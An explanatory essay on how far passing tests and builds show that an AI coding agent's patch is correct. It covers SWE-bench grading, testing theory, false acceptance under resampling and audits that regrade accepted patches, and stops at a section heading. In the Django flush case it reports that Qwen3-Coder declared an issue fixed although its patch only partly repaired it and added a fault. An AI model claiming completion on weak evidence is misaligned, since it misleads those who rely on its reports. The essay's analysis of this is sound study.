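# Whether passing tests and builds show that an AI agent's software is correct, and how far automated checking reaches beyond code

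## What a passing test says, and what it leaves out

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers automated much of this work long ago, and AI companies now use the same tools to judge code written by AI. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits it and runs commands to carry out a software task, such as fixing a reported bug. When the agent finishes, the usual evidence of success is that the tests pass and the program still builds. It matters how much this evidence proves, because researchers use it to rank models and AI labs use it to train them.

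The most basic test is the unit test, a small program that runs part of the software on chosen inputs and reports pass or fail. A regression test checks that a later change has not broken behaviour that already worked. The build is the process that turns source code into something a computer can run. It produces build artefacts, such as compiled programs, container images (packages holding a program and everything it needs to run), logs, screenshots, and coverage reports that list which lines the tests executed. Many teams run the build and the tests automatically on every proposed change, a practice called continuous integration. A "green pipeline" means that every step in this process succeeded. Tests, builds and pipelines are all checks, meaning automated procedures that accept or reject a piece of work.

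A check needs a standard. The specification is the statement of what the software must do. It can be written in a formal mathematical language, but in everyday development it is more often a bug report or a paragraph of documentation. The oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right for a given input. In a unit test, the oracle is usually the assertions, a line or two at the end that compare a result with something the programmer wrote down in advance. A specification covers every input the software may meet, while the assertions cover only the few inputs in the test and the features of the result that the programmer thought to check.

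Reinforcement learning uses a check as a reward. The model attempts a task many times, the check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Any mistake in the check therefore affects what the model learns.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the evidence about coding agents comes from one benchmark, *SWE-bench*, and its descendants. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) drew its tasks from GitHub, where users report problems as "issues" and developers propose changes as "pull requests". They started with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers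 to review 1,699 of them and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

Each task splits the human pull request in two. The code change becomes the reference patch, and the test changes become hidden tests, which grade the agent's work without the agent seeing them. The agent gets only the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. Grading then runs as follows:

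1. The grading program restores the repository to its earlier state and installs it.
2. It adds the human author's tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch. A patch that will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to mend its formatting, scores zero.
4. It runs the test files that the human author had edited, and records a pass or a fail for each test.
5. It compares the results with two lists made earlier with the reference patch. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they stand for the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they stand for behaviour that the fix should leave alone.

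The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. A patch that passes all the fail-to-pass tests but breaks one of the others, which Jimenez and colleagues call "Breaking Resolved", scores the same as no patch.

The rule is strict, but it may apply to few tests. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a single test is often the only evidence that the agent fixed the reported problem. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the human pull request touched, so a passing patch may introduce new bugs elsewhere in the project. "Resolved" means only that the agent's patch passes the same listed tests as the human patch.

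That meaning matters more as scores rise. The best model in the original paper resolved 1.96% of the tasks; by February 2026 the leading score on the Verified subset was 80.9%. The rule has also spread to other benchmarks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists successors for other programming languages, for faults in visual interfaces and for longer tasks. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports results on a Java benchmark that defines a resolved issue the same way.

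### A worked case: Django's flush method

Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a terminal command called "migrate" that changes the structure of a database. Programs often hold their output in a buffer and release it in batches; flushing forces out whatever is waiting. Riccardi reported in *flush() on self.stdout/stderr management commands doesn't work* that during a long migration the terminal showed "Running migrations:" and then nothing until the work was over. Riccardi expected to see the migration's name before the work began and "OK" when it finished. The migrate command did call flush, but the call had no effect.

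The bug was in OutputWrapper, a small object that passes most requests from Django's commands to the real output. Its flush method, however, came from Python's standard library and did nothing, as Ruggles had found about two years earlier in *Flushing stdout in django-admin command*. The human fix gave the wrapper its own flush method. Debian's *base.py*, a copy of the source from Django 6.0.2, still has that method, which calls the underlying output's flush method if there is one.

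Riccardi's ticket is number 32094 in Django's tracker, while SWE-bench numbers the task 13516, after the pull request that fixed it. Gao used the task as one of the cases in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, a November 2026 study of how coding agents interpret evidence. Gao gave it to two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, each under two sets of working conditions. Unlike agents on SWE-bench proper, these received pass-or-fail results for named checks as they worked. Devstral wrote a guarded flush method both times, much like the human one. Qwen left the wrapper's flush method empty both times and added a line to the write method, so that every write flushed the output. All four patches passed the official test and the further official checks that Gao selected, and Qwen declared the issue fixed.

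The official test replaces the real output's flush method with a mock, a stand-in that records whether anything has called it. It then runs a tiny command that writes "Working...", calls flush and writes "OK". Gao traced where each flush came from:

| Step | Human repair | Qwen's repair |
|---|---|---|
| The command writes "Working..." | no flush | flush recorded |
| The command calls flush | flush recorded | nothing reaches the output |
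| The command writes "OK" | no flush | flush recorded |
| The command ends and Python discards the wrapper | flush recorded | nothing reaches the output |
| Assertion: has anything called flush? | yes, pass | yes, pass |

The mock's "called" flag shows only whether the mock was called at some point in the run, and nothing resets it between steps. The assertion therefore gives the same result whichever step caused the flush. Debian's *tests.py* for Django 6.0.1 still had the same assertion.

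Gao gives a short proof that these test results cannot show whether an explicit flush reaches the output. Let *T* be the test's results on the original code, an agent's patch and the reference patch, and let *O* be 1 if the flush reaches the output and 0 if not. Qwen and Devstral both have *T* = (fail, pass, pass), but *O* = 0 for Qwen and 1 for Devstral. Equal inputs must give equal answers, so no rule that takes only *T* as its input can recover *O*, however many times the same test is run.

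The last event in the human column also points to a flaw in the test, which was written to show that flush works but could pass without the command ever calling flush. When Gao deleted the flush call from the test's command, the human repair still passed, because Python flushed the wrapper during cleanup and that set the flag. With the call removed and the wrapper kept alive, the assertion failed.

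Two further experiments revealed differences between the repairs. In one, Gao cleared the mock's record after a write, then called flush; the human and Devstral versions passed, and Qwen's failed. In the other, the underlying output could accept text but had no flush method. Django's original code and the human repair both wrote to this object successfully, but Qwen's patch raised an exception, a regression that none of the selected official tests caught.

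"Half a repair and one new fault" seems a fair description of the patch. If every write flushes itself, Riccardi's migration would show its progress on time, which is what a person watching the terminal wanted. But the ticket was about flush(), which still did nothing. When Gao changed the test's command to write straight to the underlying output while still calling the wrapper's flush(), the mock recorded no flush. The patch also crashes on outputs without a flush method, which is a fault however one reads the ticket.

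The case shows that this failure can happen and how. We can't infer how often it happens from one issue and one distinct patch, in a study that chose its tasks for their relevance to this kind of failure. Estimating the frequency requires audits that strengthen the tests and regrade old patches.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A check can pass work that is wrong (a false acceptance), as the Django test did with Qwen's patch, or fail work that is right (a false rejection). OpenAI gives an example of false rejection from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. The task was to make a diagram generator read type hints, the notes in which programmers declare what kind of data a variable holds. The human developer happened to write a new function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any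 other name fails at the import, before any assertion runs. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks whose tests call functions first introduced by the reference patch, but they missed this one.

A related fault affects a benchmark task based on sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The pull request behind the task fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one, so an agent can do exactly what the description asks and still fail.

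Both kinds of error arise, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, not as a general standard for any solution. Because the test's author already knows what the fix looks like, the test can be stricter than the issue in one place (requiring a particular function name) and looser in another (accepting any flush).

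A stricter test may accept fewer incorrect patches but reject more correct ones, as happens when only the reference patch can pass. Gao's reset experiment guards against this by requiring an explicit flush to reach the output while still allowing programmers to flush on every write.

### Evidence in rising order of demand

"It works" can mean several things, and each demands more than the one before:

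1. It compiles. The build accepts the source code, which rules out errors of grammar and, in many languages, mismatched types of data. What the program computes remains open.
2. It runs. The program starts and gets through at least one input without crashing.
3. The visible tests pass. The program meets the assertions on the inputs tested, but the agent could use those same tests while writing the code and may have fitted the code to them.
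4. The hidden tests pass. The agent had no sight of the assertions, which makes fitting harder. The tests can still be too weak to tell a good repair from a bad one.
5. A maintainer accepts it. Someone responsible for the project has judged that the change does what the project wants, in a form the project is willing to look after.
6. It works in use. The change holds up with real data, alongside other software and over time.

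SWE-bench measures the fourth stage. The stages are ordered by how demanding they are, but work that passes a later stage can still fail an earlier one. For example, a good solution to the pylint issue could satisfy a maintainer but fail the hidden tests. Formal proof is separate from the list because it covers every permitted input and does not depend on running the program.

The history of Django's flush method shows why the last two stages are separate from testing. Around 2013 chroto24, in *Add flushing of stdout and stderr for the `manage.py runserver` management command*, offered a patch that flushed the output after writes for one command, the same idea as Qwen's. A maintainer declined it because Python already had a switch for unbuffered output. Around 2018 Ruggles proposed a flush method, and another maintainer closed the ticket because the project meant to move its commands to a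 logging system instead. Riccardi's ticket later succeeded with nearly the same code as Ruggles's, adding only the guard. A test of Ruggles's proposal could have confirmed that flush reached the output, but not whether Django should offer that behaviour, which was for the maintainers to decide.

Around the start of 2025, after acceptance, Johnson reported in *Fix ignored exceptions in OutputWrapper.flush()* that two projects running on Python 3.13 logged errors after their tests had passed. When Python discarded the wrapper, the cleanup called the new flush method, but the underlying output had already closed. Gao later found that the same cleanup path set the flag in the official test. Johnson worked out that the error had been there all along and that older versions of Python had hidden it outside their development mode. The maintainers changed how the wrapper relates to Python's standard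 output classes and added a regression test for the closed output.

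## What theory says tests and proofs can establish

One extra experiment exposed the fault in Qwen's Django patch. Between 1969 and 1982, computer scientists worked out most of the answer to whether any number of tests could show that a patch is right.

### Why passing tests do not add up to correctness

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, yet its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Testing a sample of pairs could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs,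 but never to show ...".

The remark has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying them all. That works for a function of one byte, which has 256 inputs, but not for Dijkstra's multiplier. Larger programs are also less likely to be correct. If each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole is correct with probability about *p*^*N*, so a program with a hundred components at 99% each has only about a 37% chance of being correct.

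Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, asked whether a well-chosen set of tests could do what exhaustive testing cannot. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates their definitions in logical notation. A test set is a collection of inputs, and it succeeds if the program gives the right output on all of them. A selection criterion is a rule for which test sets count as thorough, such as "run every statement at least once". Two properties matter:

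- A criterion is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that either all succeed or all fail.
- A criterion is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion fails.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, a single successful test set that meets it proves the program correct. If the program were wrong, validity implies that some test set meeting the criterion would fail. Reliability implies that if one fails, they all do, so the test set that succeeded would have failed too.

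Neither reliability nor validity is much use alone. The criterion "run Django's official flush test" allows only one test set, so it is reliable, but it is not valid for Qwen's patch. The criterion "run any one input" is always valid, because any failing input is among those it permits, but it is unreliable for any program that is right on some inputs and wrong on others. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) reports, from later work by Weyuker and Ostrand, that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program. This is because if a criterion is not valid, none of its test sets fails, so they all agree and the criterion is reliable.

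Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every statement, or even every path through a program, is usually not enough to guarantee that the program is correct. For example, a function might double a number when it should square it. If the function has only one statement and one path, testing it with the number 2 gives 100% coverage and the right answer, 4.

Howden proved in 1976 that no general procedure can produce, for every program, a finite test set whose success guarantees correctness. Such a set always exists, because one failing input is enough for an incorrect program and any set is enough for a correct one, but a general procedure for finding it would solve the halting problem. For any program *Q*, a second program *P* can take a number *n*, run *Q* for *n* steps, and output 1 if *Q* has finished and 0 if it has not. If the specification of *P* is "always output 0",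 *P* meets it only if *Q* never finishes. The procedure would supply a finite list of values of *n*, and running *P* on them would settle whether *Q* ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for every program.

The theorem leaves room for special cases in which the tester already knows something about the program. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the set's size, or about 20 for a million candidates. Mutation testing, in which testers plant artificial faults and count how many the tests catch, similarly rules out particular alternatives to the program. But a coding agent can write a program that no one listed in advance. Bougé accordingly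 treats testing as a special case of proof. Running the tests is the easy part, and someone must also prove that a program that passes on those inputs is correct on the rest.

### Programs whose right output nobody knows

These theorems assume that the tester can recognise a right output. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, Weyuker (1982) examined what happens when that assumption fails, and called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it or if working out the right output is too difficult in practice. Some programs, including many scientific simulations, are written because nobody knows the answer. Others produce more output than anyone could check. A tester may also misunderstand the specification and confidently compare the program's output with the wrong answers.

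One remedy is a pseudo-oracle, a second program that someone else writes to the same specification. If the two programs disagree, at least one of them has a fault. They can also agree and both be wrong, since both programmers may have made the same mistake. Another remedy is metamorphic testing, which checks known relations between outputs. For example, the sine of *x* equals the sine of π − *x*, so a tester can compare the two results without knowing the correct value of either. Passing this test doesn't show that the function is correct, because a function that always returns zero would also pass.

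Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed the field in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* and gave it a common set of definitions. Their "ground truth" is an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if it accepts only what is right according to the ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. An unsound oracle therefore allows false acceptance, and an incomplete one false rejection. They note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

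Barr and colleagues also sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the source of the oracle. In 317 of them the oracle came from a formal specification, in 245 from something else, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program, and in 76 from obvious faults such as crashes. The other 56 dealt with having no automated oracle. These proportions are a poor guide to practice, though. Barr and colleagues observe that most industrial testers have no formal specification to work from and must judge the outputs themselves.

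SWE-bench gets round this with human-written tests, which is cheap and repeatable but moves the problem to whoever wrote them.

### What thousands of clean runs support

Testing can put a statistical upper limit on how often a program fails, which is a weaker conclusion than correctness. Suppose a program fails on a share θ of the inputs it meets in real use. If a tester draws *n* inputs at random from that use, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − θ)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for θ gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 passes without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses, because a program that failed at least that often would pass all 3,000 tests at most 5% of the time.

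For many products that is good enough, but Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that it falls far short of what aircraft need. A common target for a function whose failure could bring down an airliner is one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines running in parallel would still need 34 years, and any change to the software would mean starting the test again.

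Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the rate at which debugging turns up faults, but at these levels the extrapolation relies on assumptions that would take too long to check. The other approach is to run several independently written versions and choose the output by vote. If the versions failed independently, designers could multiply their small failure probabilities together, but testing cannot establish independence to the required precision either. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Flight software may still be reliable, but testing alone cannot establish that its failure probability is this small.

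The 3/*n* rule also depends on how the tester chose the inputs. Zhu and colleagues call random testing "representative" if it draws inputs at the frequencies they have in actual operation. Old Dominion University's *Choosing Tests* separates statistical tests, which estimate reliability, from defect tests, which find bugs. Unit tests are nearly always defect tests. The median SWE-bench task has 52 unit tests, but passing them all doesn't justify inferring a failure rate below about 6% (3/52), because developers picked the inputs by hand, many of the tests exercise the same code, and nearly all of them passed before the agent had changed anything.

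Hand-picked tests can be better at finding faults, since testing one empty list may reveal more than testing a thousand ordinary lists. But they don't show how likely the program is to fail in use, and repeating them adds nothing if the program is deterministic.

### What a pass is worth

There is another way to attach a probability to a pass. Instead of asking how often one program fails, it asks what share of accepted programs are correct. Let *p* be the share of an agent's attempts that are correct, *s* the share of correct attempts that the check accepts, and *f* the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. A share *ps* of all attempts is then correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and accepted. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted attempt is correct is

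*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table shows this calculation for two agents subject to the same check, using illustrative values of *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.3. Measuring *f* requires an audit.

| Out of 1,000 attempts | Stronger agent (*p* = 0.6) | Weaker agent (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 600 | 100 |
| Correct and accepted | 570 | 95 |
| Wrong attempts | 400 | 900 |
| Wrong and accepted | 120 | 270 |
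| Share of accepted attempts that are correct | 83% | 26% |

Work that passes the same test is probably right if it comes from one agent and probably wrong if it comes from the other. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by *s*/*f*, here about 3.2. A stricter test that cut *s* and *f* by the same proportion would therefore not make a pass stronger evidence of correctness. For 95% of the weaker agent's passing work to be correct with *s* still at 0.95, *f* would have to fall from 30% to about 0.6%.

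*f* is the share of wrong programs that pass, which is different from the share of passes that are wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated *f* for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from published test results on programs written by 17 models. The calculation used the original tests as the check and a much larger set, HumanEval+, as the truth. Vicuna-7B, a weak model, had 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly correct, so it takes more demanding tests to catch their mistakes.

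A stronger model's passing programs can still be more likely to be correct, because it writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose all correct programs pass. If 10% of an agent's programs are correct (*p* = 0.1) and 1.5% of its wrong ones pass (*f* = 0.015), about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. For an agent with *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.31, the figure is about 3%. But *f* is not a fixed property of a test suite, so a user who changes the model has to measure it again, as Iyengar says.

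### Resampling until something passes

When attempts take little compute, a model can keep generating programs until one passes. This can work very well if the check is perfect, but with an imperfect check, the first program to pass is correct with exactly the probability given by the formula above, however many attempts came before it. More attempts only raise the chance that some program passes.

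For the weaker agent in the previous example, the chance of an acceptance on each try is *A* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* = 0.365. The chance of ending up with a correct program within *N* tries is (*ps*/*A*)(1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*), which levels off at 26%:

| Maximum tries | At least one correct attempt (if all tries are used) | A correct program is accepted | A wrong program is accepted | Nothing is accepted |
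|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 27% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 66% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 73% | 1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 26% | 74% | 0% |

Researchers call the second column coverage, and it can make resampling look much better than it is. Given 50 tries, the model would almost certainly produce a correct program, but about three times out of four the check accepts a wrong one first.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this ceiling in practice. Using a range of models, they generated at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval problem, and 50 for each problem in MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. They used the original tests to select passing programs and the extended tests to judge which were correct. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. GPT-4o's first attempt was correct more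 often than some weaker models' passing programs, so those models could not match it even with unlimited tries. One wrong program, meant to keep only the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

They then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding nothing scored zero. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the tries themselves carried no penalty. With a large enough penalty, the best number of tries was zero. The same applies to the table above, where a wrong acceptance is 270/95 times as likely as a right one, so resampling loses points on average once the penalty for a mistake exceeds about a third of the reward for a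 success.

Real results can be worse than the flat ceiling in the table. A model usually solves the easy tasks within a few tries, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where *p* is lower and a larger share of passes are wrong. This effect was strong for Llama-3.1-70B and much weaker for the Code Llama and Command models, which could benefit from many more tries when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also found that much of the gap between models came from a minority of problems with poor tests, so better tests on those problems would raise the ceiling considerably.

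Later work has refined this result but not overturned it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) treats a sampling method's shortfall from the best possible one as depending on both the generator's coverage and the checker's errors. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) distinguishes what a model could reach with a sound checker from what a system without one delivers. Iyengar derives the formula for *N* tries and proves that the ceiling hardly matters when *N* is small. Compared with a check that rejects every wrong answer and has the same *s*, the loss is at most *N* times the average *f*. If the average *f* is 1%, five tries lose at most five percentage points. If it is 30%, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points by the fourth try and no longer guarantees anything.

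Iyengar also shows that checking can lower the success rate when only one attempt is allowed. On SWE-bench Verified, an AI model that scored patches and rejected those below 0.5 reduced the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and there was no further attempt to replace them. With more attempts, false rejection matters less because a later correct patch may be accepted, but false acceptance still limits how high the success rate can rise.

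Choosing the highest-scoring answer instead of any acceptable one can move the ceiling, because the ceiling then depends on how often the highest scores go to correct answers. In Iyengar's experiments, this helped on one set of mathematics problems and hurt on a set of science questions. Only a check with *f* = 0 removes the ceiling, and Stroebl and colleagues give the proof checker as their example.

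### What a proof is about

A proof covers every permitted input because it is based on the program's structure rather than on a sample of its behaviour. Dijkstra gives a small example with two numbers, *r* and *dd*, that satisfy 0 ≤ *r* < *dd*. The program halves *dd*, and then, if *dd* ≤ *r*, subtracts *dd* from *r*. Dijkstra's short proof shows that 0 ≤ *r* < *dd* still holds afterwards for all of the infinitely many possible starting values. Halving *dd* leaves 0 ≤ *r* < 2*dd*. If *r* is now smaller than *dd*, the condition already holds. Otherwise *dd* ≤ *r* < 2*dd*, and subtracting *dd* from *r* brings it back into range.

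They do so only if "halve" means exact halving. Many programming languages round down when they divide whole numbers. If *dd* = 3 and *r* = 2, such a language sets *dd* to 1 and then *r* to 1, which breaks the condition. The proof is valid, but it assumes arithmetic that the machine may not perform. Knuth warned of a similar gap in 1977: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it" (quoted in University of Washington course slides, 2014).

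Researchers disputed for years how much this gap matters. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked the comparison between program proofs and mathematical proofs. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use it in their own work, which exposes errors. Nobody will do this for proofs about programs, they said, because those proofs are long and dull. They added that a real program starts from somebody's informal wishes, and no formal proof can cover the step from those wishes to a formal specification.

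Defenders of verification replied that a proof's validity does not depend on its popularity. A computer can check every step of a dull proof, so people have to trust a small checking program rather than thousands of pages of proof. Engineers have since built verified compilers and operating-system kernels on that basis, which supports the reply, but it does not address the point about informal wishes.

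Fetzer (1988) raised a more philosophical objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that logic can establish facts about an algorithm or an abstract machine, but a program running on a physical computer is a causal process. Evidence about causal processes is always empirical, so no proof can guarantee what a computer will do. The article provoked angry letters, including one from ten computer scientists, Gerhart among them, who replied that verification researchers did not make the claim Fetzer was attacking. Hoare, a founder of the field, had already written in 1969 that proofs of the program, the compiler and the hardware would together give confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics. Each further proof covers something that was previously assumed, but some assumptions remain. The logician Barwise made the broader point in 1989 that all applied mathematics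 has this limit, since an engineer's calculations are about a model of the bridge and not the bridge itself.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof relates a program to a specification, and that both rest on a model of the world that the proof does not examine. In October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. A program could meet its specification and still raise that alarm if the people who wrote the specification had not thought of the moon.

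The defenders' best answer is that testing has the same weakness. A tester who has not thought of the moon will not write a test for it, whereas people writing a formal specification must at least write their assumptions down, where a critic can find them. That seems right, but unlike a proof, a test runs on an actual machine, through an actual compiler, and can fail for reasons that nobody foresaw.

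Django's flush method shows that the errors a proof can catch depend on the property being proved. A proof that "something calls flush during the command" would have succeeded for Qwen's patch, because that specification has the same defect as the official test. Trying to prove that every explicit call to flush reaches an open output would have exposed Qwen's mistake at once. It would still have missed the error with closed outputs that Johnson later reported, which appeared when two projects ran their tests on a newer version of Python.

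## Audits that strengthen the tests and regrade old patches

How reliable a pass is depends on how often the tests accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. Researchers estimate this for SWE-bench with audits, in which they improve the tests, rerun them on patches that agents have already submitted, and count the verdicts that change. Because the patches stay the same, a changed verdict must come from the changes to the tests or from a flaky test, which passes or fails at random. Careful auditors run each test many times to check for flakiness. A patch that used to pass and now fails may have been a false acceptance, and one that used to fail and now passes may have been a false rejection, but the new tests can be wrong too.

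The method is fairly cheap. Most teams on the SWE-bench leaderboard publish their patches, so auditors don't have to run the agents again.

### Program repair before language models

Earlier automatic repair tools also had this problem. They tried many small edits to fix a bug and kept any that passed the tests. The best known, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reexamined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105. For 37 of the 55 reported fixes, no patch gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the tests checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually means "no error", and ignored what it printed.

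Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on the test inputs, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of the program. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. When they reran GenProg with tests that exposed the faults in its earlier patches, it found no patches.

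*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also published in 2015, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, traced the problem to evaluations that used the same tests to guide and judge a repair. Such evaluations cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that merely fits the tests. The remedy is to judge the patch with a second, independent test suite withheld during the repair. The hidden tests in SWE-bench serve this purpose.

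EvalPlus, a 2023 project, applied the same idea to code written by language models. It expanded HumanEval into HumanEval+, the test set behind Iyengar's estimates, which has about 80 times as many tests. Some of the new tests came from altering existing inputs, for example by repeating or removing an item in a list. This works well when the task is a single function, but a SWE-bench patch may change several files in a large project, so whoever writes a new test must work out which part of the project to call and what to set up beforehand.

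### Wrong patches that passed

In *SWE-Bench+*, an early audit of SWE-bench, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined the 251 patches from SWE-Agent running GPT-4 whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. Three of the researchers read each patch alongside the human fix. They judged that 78 patches (31%) were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and had passed because the tests were weak. For another 82 (33%), the issue or its comments already contained the solution, so those patches may well be right but are poor evidence of the agent's ability. The remaining 91 (36%) were correct, including 15 that were more thorough than the human fix.

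People who check patches by reading them also make mistakes. Aleithan and colleagues give an agent's patch to make OrderedSet, a Django collection, reversible as one example of an incorrect fix. They say its output differs from the human fix's because the human fix reverses the whole underlying dictionary and the agent's reverses only the keys. But reversing a dictionary in Python already gives just its keys, in reverse order, so the two fixes as described return the same items.

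Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, relied more on running code. They collected 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified. First they ran each project's full test suite, not just the test files changed in the human pull request, which closes the gap that Brand and Denain pointed out. This exposed 68 patches (7.8%) that broke something the human patch left working. One Django patch, for instance, encoded session data in an old format that Django's decoder for that format could not read.

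They then used a tool called PatchDiff to compare each patch's behaviour with that of the reference patch. PatchDiff prompts a language model with both patches to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. To remove flaky tests, they ran every candidate test 20 times with each patch. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

One difference came from a sympy issue in which creating a point with a certain setting off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The human developer corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which fixed the reported crash but let imaginary coordinates through. PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with imaginary coordinates, and only the human version rejected it.

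Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and found 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide on the other 51. Assuming the sample was typical, and adding the patches that had failed the full test suites, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, at about $1.60 per task. Two of them reviewed the cases where an agent's patch and the human patch gave different results. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test removed the *x* and *y* values from the same rows. One agent's patch dropped missing values from *x* and *y* separately, which worked on that test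 but raised an error when only *x* had a missing value, because the two lists then differed in length.

They also found a bug in the grading program. The program reads the test log to work out which tests passed, but it misread tests whose names ran over two lines. In one case it recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. The bug caused errors in the test lists of more than half the tasks in each set. On Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrongly accepted patches and the corrected log reader exposed 79, with a small overlap. Together they exposed 345 across both sets. The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 entries on Verified and 18 of the 44 on Lite. Verified's first and second entries, which had scored 55% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

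A year later, a team with the same lead author found far more. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) regraded the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 entries ranked highest on Verified at the end of 2025, and their tests rejected 2,184. The top entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and all 30 entries changed rank.

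| Audit | Passing patches | Method | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251, from one agent | Reading each patch | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents | Running all the project's tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | the same 877 | Adding PatchDiff and inspecting a sample | about 11% |
| UTBoost's tests | 11,041, from 30 entries | GPT-4o's extra tests | 1% |
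| SWE-ABS | the same 11,041 | Coverage and planted faults | 20% |

The last two rows describe the same patches, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from the tests. For these patches, UTBoost strengthened the tests for 10 of the 500 tasks, while SWE-ABS strengthened them for 251. A low figure from an audit may therefore mean only that the auditors' tests were weak.

### How SWE-ABS finds the gaps

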